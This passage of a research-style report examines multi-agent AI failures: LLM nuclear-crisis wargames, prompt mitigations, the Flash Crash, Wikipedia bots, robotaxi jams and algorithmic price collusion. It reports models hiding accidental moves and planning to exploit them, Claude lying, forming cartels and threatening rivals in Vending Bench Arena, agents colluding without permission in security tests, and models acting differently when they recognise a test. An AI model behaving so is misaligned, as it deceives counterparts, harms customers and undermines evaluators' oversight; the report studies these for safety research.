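Payne's simulation also had an accident rule. Whenever a side chose a move at 125 or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15% chance that the program would replace it with a move one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's own estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. Only the side whose move was replaced learned that it was an accident.

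Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but no model ever said that a move had been unintended, and some planned to exploit the impression an accident had made. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and attributed them to the other leader's character. An explanation could have cleared up the misunderstanding, although the opponent might not have believed it.

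The rule also accounts for two of the three times a side reached strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose 725 once and 950 once, and the program raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war itself. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, but the main text is clear that it did not. Safety testers should still count GPT-5.2's two choices as extreme. They show that a model that stops just short of the worst move has little protection against an error in carrying out its orders.

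### Whether simple changes reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the eight-nation simulation with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and tested changes that a user without technical training could make. They ran each version ten times, each time from a scenario with no initial incident.

| Change | Average score per nation | Reduction |
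|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely choices rarer, some of which were very violent in this simulation. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting eliminated nuclear strikes, which had already been rare. Warning it about the dangers of escalation had much less effect than asking it to reason about how to avoid them.

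Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because they tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so they could not tell whether the nations were being prudent or just passive. Conflict also still grew during the simulation. The average score on the last day was 11.1 without changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt, each well above the average for the whole run.

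The changes also applied to all eight nations at once. A country that used such a prompt in a real crisis could not assume its opponent would do the same. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed more restraint than its opponents and lost every game against another model. Those games rewarded escalation, so its losses do not prove that restraint fails in general. Testing that would require giving the prompt to only one side, in a game where escalation can also hurt the side that escalates.

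### Model, prompt or game

In 2026, two articles in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks* proposed different reasons for the escalation in these simulations. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute it to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, but much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would.

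League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). They had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves in their own words. The models held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and consider their explanation a hypothesis.

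Two other studies help test these explanations because both included GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for a single decision at the end of a fictional crisis. It told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, without a score or a way to win.

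| Experiment | How GPT-5.2 behaved |
|---|---|
| Touchent, English prompts | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Payne, deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 100% of appearances |
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The measures are not identical, but the model alone cannot explain such large differences between experiments that used the same model. These differences support League and Dawson's suspicion that the rules and objectives matter a great deal.

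Models also behaved very differently in the same game, so the game does not fully explain their behavior either. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where neither side was ahead, GPT-5.2 always launched and Claude Opus 4.6 never did when prompted in English. Payne ran one scenario about whether a country's allies trust it with three different pairings. Claude and Gemini reached 850, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at 125.

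Panda and Reddie's explanation doesn't easily account for these differences, since leading models probably learn from much of the same writing on strategy. Later training also seems to matter. GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear strikes per run in the eight-nation simulation, while GPT-4, which had been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched none. Payne suspects that such training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint, but sees it as a high threshold that enough pressure can overcome.

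The prompt can have a large effect even when the game and the model stay the same. Touchent tested nine models in a crisis that one side was certain to win without a nuclear launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%; when it asked for the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with their victims, which would fit a version of Panda and Reddie's argument. But five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so the effect also depends on the model.

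Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from changes in wording. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats or use by at most 8 percentage points. The country the model was advising mattered more, with an average share of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. They do not call this bias, since real states have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies.

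Their benchmark also shows why a few runs can mislead. They asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could have seen such a difference by chance.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of the causes. It would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary whether players choose from a list or describe their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. The players would need to respond to each other's moves over several turns. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues asked for single decisions, which can measure how readily a model recommends force but not whether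 two models drive each other to use more of it.

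## Coordination failures recorded in deployed systems

A failure in a deployed system can't be rerun hundreds of times like an experiment, and the record may not include every message the agents exchanged, because it was usually kept by a company, regulator or website for another purpose. For each case we need to know whether the agents' effects on one another caused the harm, and whether the agents were learning. In most of the well-documented cases, the agents followed fixed rules, as did the two programs on Amazon that drove up the price of a biology book. These cases are therefore better evidence about feedback between agents than about learning.

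### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from the official investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), summarized in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

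The investigators traced the fall to one large sale. A mutual fund company wanted to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The timeline below combines the SEC's chronology with reports on the investigation in Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

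| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:00 pm | The Dow Jones index is down 161 points, or about 1.5%, amid worries about Greek debt |
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts to sell contracts worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | E-Mini prices fall about 3%, and traders who buy futures while selling shares carry the fall into the stock market |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency trading programs trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
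| Close | The Dow is down 348 points, after a drop of nearly 1,000 |

The high-frequency programs were quickly buying contracts and reselling them to one another. In those 15 seconds they traded about 135 contracts for each one they kept, so the high volume did not mean that many investors wanted to buy. But the fund's program responded only to volume, selling faster as volume rose.

The loop gain from the arms-race model shows when such selling would reinforce itself. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the next minute. Selling S contracts then adds mS to the volume, which raises the program's next sales by 0.09mS. The loop gain is 0.09m, so the selling accelerates if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times a minute. The ratio of 135 does not measure m, because it includes contracts from every seller, but it shows how far volume exceeded real demand.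 Just after the 15 seconds in the table, the exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover, as we would expect if a feedback loop had been driving the fall.

CME, which ran the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were going through. The 1.3% figure is a fair reason to doubt that one seller could cause the crash alone, but the 9% figure is weak evidence, because a program that sells 9% of recent volume will account for roughly 9% of trading however much extra trading it provokes.

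A second dispute began in 2015, when US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, called spoofing. The plea did not settle how much the false orders had moved prices that afternoon.

The evidence that automated traders amplified the fall is therefore stronger than the evidence about what started it. The fund's program did not learn, and it is unclear whether any of the high-frequency programs adjusted their own rules during the crash, because trading firms keep their methods secret.

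### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia lets approved programs, called bots, make routine edits. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how often bots reverted, or undid, one another's edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years in what Tsvetkova and colleagues called "sterile" fights.

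In Tsvetkova and colleagues' data, bots made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of those edits were reverts, so the count of 105 reverts does not mean that bots fight more than people do. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 many editions started taking these links from a central database, Wikidata, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had since ended.

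Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argued that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were not conflict. They collected 561,936 bot reverts on articles and counted how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same page.

| Between two bots on one article | Reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One revert, with no reply | 528,104 | 94% |
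| One revert each | 25,528 | 4.5% |
| More than two reverts | 8,304 | 1.5% |

They then looked at what the bots had been doing. Two kinds of link maintenance made up 95.8% of the reverts. One case that Tsvetkova and colleagues had mentioned in interviews involved the bots Xqbot and DarknessBot:

1. A page titled "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen, sent readers on to the main article, whose title had a longer dash.
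2. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the main title. The old page now led to a page that led to the article, so Xqbot pointed it straight to the new title.
3. Months later, another editor removed the spaces. DarknessBot pointed the old page back to where it had led before.

DarknessBot reverted Xqbot under the usual definition of a revert, but both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between people over punctuation. Another bot, Addbot, undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. It was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant, a task Wikipedia's volunteers had approved in advance.

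The two teams also interpreted the slow pace of the reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that a bot typically took about a month to respond and saw this as a sign of long disputes. Geiger and Halfaker found a median gap of 62 days and considered it more typical of upkeep. Unlike Geiger and Halfaker, Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, so two bots that each corrected the other once on many different pages would appear to be in a persistent conflict.

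Some real conflicts remain. In the two most extreme cases, the same two bots each reverted the other 41 times on one article. But at most 6% of the reverts were part of any exchange, and some of those could also be routine, since people may rename an article back and forth. The bots followed fixed rules throughout. Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which gave them inside knowledge and perhaps a stake in the result, but they published their data and code.

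### Robotaxis that obstruct one another

Robotaxi fleets put many copies of one driving program on the same streets. In the clearest case of harm caused by interaction alone, Waymo's cars repeatedly woke people living next to a San Francisco car park in August 2024 by honking at one another. ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) attributes the honking to software meant to prevent slow collisions. A car sounded its horn when another vehicle reversed toward it, which led to chain reactions, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. The rule makes sense among human drivers, and a test of one car would have found nothing wrong. The cars did not learn to stop honking, and Waymo had to change the software.

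Robotaxis have also physically blocked one another. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes how, in December 2025, two Waymo cars touched at low speed while turning around in a dead end and left a third unable to pass. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a rare case involving two companies' cars. In November 2026, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between it and another Waymo. One car's mistake started that jam, so it is not a case in which every agent behaved correctly.

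When many cars stop at once, the cause may have nothing to do with interaction between them. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". Gioino (2026) adds that the cars froze simultaneously and trapped some passengers for up to two hours. If a central system failed, each car would have stopped even on an empty road. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the Fourth of July. Interaction probably didn't cause that either, unless the cars had been competing for chargers.

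### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented robotaxi failure involved both a shared cause and interaction between vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

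Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) later told California's regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

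The cars were competing for the remote staff's attention, but each had no information about how many others were requesting it. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The queue grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. If waiting cars also block others that then need help, the staff can fall behind at a lower level of demand. For example, if there are 9 original requests a minute and every five requests lead to one more, the total rises to 9/(1 − 0.2), or about 11 a minute, which is more than the staff can answer.

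These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not said whether blocked cars added to the backlog. But Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that images from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage would explain.

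Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

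The count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, and some of that congestion would have happened without any robotaxis. The count therefore does not measure the harm from the backlog either. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate, because not every stop was at a signal.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several vehicles. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already on the road still had to get off it.

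Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. Like the remote staff, the hotline was overloaded because many cars needed attention at once.

Waymo admits that a backlog formed, but it is unknown how many of the stops the backlog caused. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars learned anything during the evening. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change directly addresses the correlation between the cars, whereas hiring more staff would only let the system handle more requests.

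### Language-model agents in use

There is much less public evidence about language-model agents. Real-world behaviour inspired Anthropic's contradictory-orders experiment, but the company does not say when or how often it saw that behaviour, or what damage resulted. Similar disputes have therefore probably occurred outside the laboratory, but we can't tell whether they go as far as those in the experiment or whether people usually step in first.

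System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place to report such behaviour, but in August 2026 Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests in them: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Here learning changed how agents treated one another, but the businesses were simulated.

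Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses three recent incidents that reached real organisations. In two, agents coordinated without permission during security tests, and in the third, human hackers used a team of Claude agents for espionage. The first two are closer to collusion and the third is misuse, so none of them is miscoordination.

It is also uncertain how much interaction contributed to the first two. In the test at OpenAI, some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue and used techniques other agents had found. This in-context adaptation probably made the group more capable. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to come across the others' messages unless it was already misbehaving, so contact with the group may have strengthened a tendency the agents shared from the start. The agents also ran with weaker safeguards than a released product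 normally has, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

These incidents were among the most prominent of the year, and Anderson did not set out to survey all failures. A cyberattack attracts more attention than two coding agents undoing each other's work would. The lack of public cases of miscoordination is therefore poor evidence that it is rare, especially since pairs of agents often failed at shared programming tasks in CooperBench.

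### What the records leave out

Robotaxis block public streets, where anyone can film them, but basic figures on the stalled cars still took weeks to appear. Almost three weeks after the power cut, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had not disclosed how many cars had stalled. The company first told the regulator that its data on stops was confidential. On 30 January it released the totals but not the place or length of each stop, so the city cannot check which ones blocked an emergency route. When coding agents disrupt one another inside a company, there is usually no regulator to request even the totals.

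The logs that do exist rarely record why an agent stopped or failed. Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. San Francisco's records come mostly from calls by the public, and the SFMTA believes they greatly undercount the disruption to public transport because staff were busy keeping service running. Waymo and the city disagree even on how many cars first responders had moved by hand. Waymo knew of two, while the city had documented at least four.

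Incident databases have a similar gap. OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the honking to the cars' "use and feature design". That is accurate, but it does not identify the interaction between the cars, which were honking at each other, as the cause. A count of interaction failures based on recorded causes would therefore miss this incident.

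Identifying coordination failures requires more than a complete public log of what each agent did. Every Wikipedia edit is public, yet researchers mistook bots' maintenance edits for conflict until others examined what the bots were for. A log of robotaxi stops would need to record what was in front of each car, whether it belonged to the same fleet, and how long any request for help had waited. A log of coding agents' changes would need to show whose work each change removed and whether both users wanted it.

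## What a simulation can establish about a deployed system

Simulations avoid the gaps in records from real use, but researchers have to show that their results carry over to a deployed system with different users, rules and numbers of agents. How hard that is depends on what they claim.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The failure is possible | One well-documented run, and a check that a bug or an instruction did not produce it |
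| A certain factor causes it in the model | Runs that differ only in that factor, repeated from several independent starting points |
| It will occur at a certain rate in use | Test conditions that arise about as often in the simulation as in use |
| It will do a certain amount of harm in use | The rate, plus field data on the damage and on what limits it |

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a failure mode, which is a mechanism through which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the failure's probability and severity. Most experiments with language-model agents identify failure modes, and some also identify causes, but few provide enough evidence to estimate a risk.

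A few runs without a nuclear launch can't rule out a substantial launch rate. GPT-4 launched no nuclear weapons in ten runs of the eight-nation simulation that began without an incident. If the true chance of a launch were p per run, the probability of seeing none in ten runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches 26%. Ten thousand runs would estimate p far more precisely, but only for that scenario. The launch rate in deployment also depends on how often real situations resemble it.

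### How test conditions differ from use

Many experiments offer agents a fixed list of moves, which can shape the result. Payne's nuclear crisis game had 30 moves, and League and Dawson suspect that such designs encourage escalation. The number of options can also matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained pairs of simulated sellers by Q-learning and measured their prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The average was 0.64 when sellers chose from 15 prices, 0.33 with 50 prices over the same range, and 0.23 with 200. Part of this fall may have occurred because training always lasted two million steps, so sellers with more prices to choose from tried each one fewer times.

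A simulation that uses copies of one model can look worse or better than reality. The copies crowd onto the same resource more than a mixed population would, but they also agree on a convention more easily. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that research on pricing algorithms has almost always given every firm the same algorithm, usually in markets with only two firms. Theory and experiments with people suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms.

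Simulated agents usually start each run with no memory of earlier ones, whereas deployed agents and their operators learn from what went wrong. Waymo changed the software that made its cars honk at one another, so a simulation that let the honking continue for a year would have overstated the total amount of honking. Short runs can also understate a problem if agents need months of experience to learn a harmful routine.

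People and institutions also intervene in deployed systems. A simulation of the Flash Crash that left out the exchange's automatic trading pause might have shown prices falling further. But a simulation with a human supervisor who is always available would be too optimistic. A realistic model of the San Francisco power cut would have to limit how many requests Waymo's remote staff can handle.

Results also depend on the prompt's wording, as with the agents that synchronised under one description of their positions but not another. More runs with the same prompt do not solve this problem. Suppose the average failure rate across all reasonable wordings is 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. After 1,000 runs with one wording, the estimate of that average still has a standard error of 20 points. Splitting the 1,000 runs evenly among 100 wordings would cut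 it to about 2.4 points.

A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. It might be more careful if it infers that testers are watching, or more reckless in an invented war because nobody can be hurt. If a model recognises a share q of test runs, the failure rate that testers observe is

f = q f₁ + (1 − q) f₀

where f₁ is the rate in runs it recognises and f₀ the rate in the others. A model that recognises 80% of runs, never fails in those and fails in 10% of the rest would show a rate of only 2%. In real use, where it would have less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 10%. Testers can look for this effect by making the same scenario more or less realistic. But that also changes the wording, so they need several versions at each level of realism. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested helps only if the model writes its suspicion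 down.

### How a threshold moves with the number of agents

Laboratory groups are usually small, and it is not obvious how to scale up their results. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated financial market and found that neither the number nor the percentage of harmful agents needed to bring down a group stays the same as the group grows. If five harmful agents can bring down a group of 100, for example, it does not follow that five agents, or 5%, is what it would take to bring down a group of 2,000.

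Their agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded in a shared market for 30 simulated days. Harmful agents promoted an asset to push up its price, as in a pump-and-dump fraud. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and, on the same day, the price was badly distorted or the market came under severe stress. The researchers varied the share of harmful agents in markets of six sizes, with 12 runs per setting. The share at which half the runs collapsed fell from 4.7% with 100 agents to 2.2% with 2,000.

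| Basis for the estimate | Harmful agents needed among 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Same number as in a group of 100 | 5 |
| Same share as in a group of 100 | 94 |
| Simulation with 2,000 agents | 44 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern with a technique from physics called finite-size scaling, which relates a threshold to the size of the system.

1. Let α be the share of harmful agents among N. Suppose their direct influence grows in proportion to αN^δ, and the reaction it sets off among the other agents grows in proportion to N^ζ.
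2. If the market collapses when the product of the two reaches a fixed level, then αN^(δ+ζ) is constant at the threshold.
3. The threshold share is therefore proportional to N^(−ν), where ν = δ + ζ, and the threshold number of harmful agents is proportional to N^(1−ν).

The data gave ν ≈ 0.22, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.28. Each doubling of the market therefore lowers the threshold share by about 14% and raises the threshold number by about 71%. The experiment measured only the sum ν, so it does not separate the effect of direct influence from that of the later reaction.

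Doubling the average number of connections per agent in the network also lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents follow social information more closely barely changed it. A test with the right number of agents but too few connections could therefore still miss the danger.

These thresholds apply only inside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoffs that define a collapse, and language models controlled only a few of the agents, while the rest followed fixed rules. Runs without language models showed the same downward trend, though its size is uncertain because these runs were repeated fewer times. In another kind of fraud, harmful agents created artificial trading volume, and the market never collapsed even when 12% of agents took part. Extending the formula to 100,000 agents would give a threshold of about 1%, but no run came near that size. A designer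 can use this method to check whether a threshold is still changing at the largest size tested. If it is, the deployed system needs a larger test or a wide safety margin.

### Pricing algorithms in simulations and at petrol stations

Pricing offers a rare chance to compare a simulation with field data. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated sellers of similar products repeatedly choose from 15 prices at the same time. Each seller used a form of Q-learning that keeps a separate estimate for every situation s, here the pair of prices from the previous round:

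Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

After charging price a and earning profit π, the seller moves to situation s′ and adds the value of its best next price a′, discounted by δ = 0.95. The learning rate is α. Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is average profit after training, πᴺ is profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and πᴹ is profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. The sellers had no instruction to collude and could not communicate.

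Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round to find out what kept prices high. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

Critics doubted that this could happen in a real market. One objection is that the sellers learn too slowly. With typical settings, they needed 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices in the German petrol market change about once an hour, and 850,000 hours is 97 years. Q-learning is slow because it updates only one of 3,375 estimates per round, so the objection has less force against algorithms that generalise from one price to nearby prices. Another objection is that the simulations are unrealistic. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that simulated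 sellers experiment freely, whereas a real firm would lose a lot of money by doing so. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The outcome also depends on how the sellers learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which sellers that learned only from prices they had charged came close to monopoly prices, while sellers that also calculated what other prices would have earned priced competitively.

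Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection that the sellers take too long to learn. Profits began to rise long before the sellers' strategies settled, and firms could train their algorithms before using them. But when the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Because the sellers were still learning, the gain then recovered much of that loss in under a tenth of the original training time.

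Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and then switched learning off. Prices were high again, and when one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in almost every pair. But the rival usually also cut its price after a forced increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. In 89% of pairs, the sellers returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of prices. This alone does not rule out punishment, because two sellers that charged a low price for one round after any mismatch and then went back to a high one would also return from every combination.

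The stronger evidence is that sellers could have earned more. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But a seller that planned the best series of prices against its partner's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average, or 10.4% more in five pairs trained until they settled. High prices therefore lasted because neither seller discovered the more profitable plan. When sellers that had not trained together were paired with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

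The main field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same main title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

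Adopters' margins might have risen anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. This method assumes that a brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software, which would be wrong if the brand changed its pricing policy at the same time.

| Local market | Estimated effect of adoption on margins |
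|---|---|
| All markets together | Up about 15% |
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Up almost 40% |

An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors reported 9% instead of 15%, and 28% for two-station markets where both stations adopted. The pattern was the same, but the size of the effect is less certain than a single figure suggests.

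The pattern supports the simulation's central prediction. Margins rose only where competitors could respond to one another, and in small markets only where all of them had adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations forecast demand, margins should also have risen at stations without a local competitor. The pattern makes it more plausible that pricing algorithms can weaken competition outside a simulation.

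The data do not show that the stations' software learned to collude in the way Calvano's sellers did. Nobody outside the companies knows which programs the stations used, whether those programs learned from experience, or whether competing stations bought the same one. A shared supplier could raise prices by pooling information, without any learned strategy. After adoption, stations became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, which could be punishment or ordinary price matching. Margins rose over a couple of years, far sooner than we would expect from Q-learning with hourly updates. We also can't directly compare the sizes of the two effects, because the profit gain of 70 to 90% is a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, while the 40% is a rise in margins.

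### Whether the experiments study multi-agent systems

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that many experiments with language models leave out what makes a system multi-agent. It compares this research with the field of multi-agent systems, which dates from the 1980s, and makes four complaints.

- **Social behaviour:** developers train models alone to answer users, then assign them roles in a prompt. Some "teams" amount to a majority vote among separate answers.
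- **Environment:** most of about 110 papers they reviewed used worlds made of text, with discrete steps and predictable rules.
- **Timing and communication:** agents usually take turns or work in parallel without affecting one another. Only 22 papers explicitly modelled or discussed agents that act at their own pace, in a field where one list has over 1,400 papers. Agents also mostly communicate in ordinary language, which is costly and ambiguous.
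- **Emergence:** of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a way to measure it.

The complaint about timing matters most for predicting failures. In the two-route traffic model, the endless swings depended on drivers switching at the same time, so an experiment that makes agents take turns may remove the failure it is meant to detect.

La Malfa and colleagues also present arguments against their own view. Companies build useful systems in which a central program assigns the work, and these may need neither social training nor an open environment. Better memory may remove some of the problems with text. Biologists and economists often observe emergent behaviour, such as flocking or market crashes, before they can measure it. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) agrees that developers are repeating known ideas, but argues that language models add flexibility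 and general knowledge that earlier agents lacked.

Later work has dealt with some of the complaints. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) presents software that lets existing models take in new information while they are still thinking or doing another task. The tests covered video, games and monitoring, so they show that models can work this way but not how groups of them would behave. In CooperBench and Anthropic's experiments on shared code, agents already worked at the same time and could disrupt one another.

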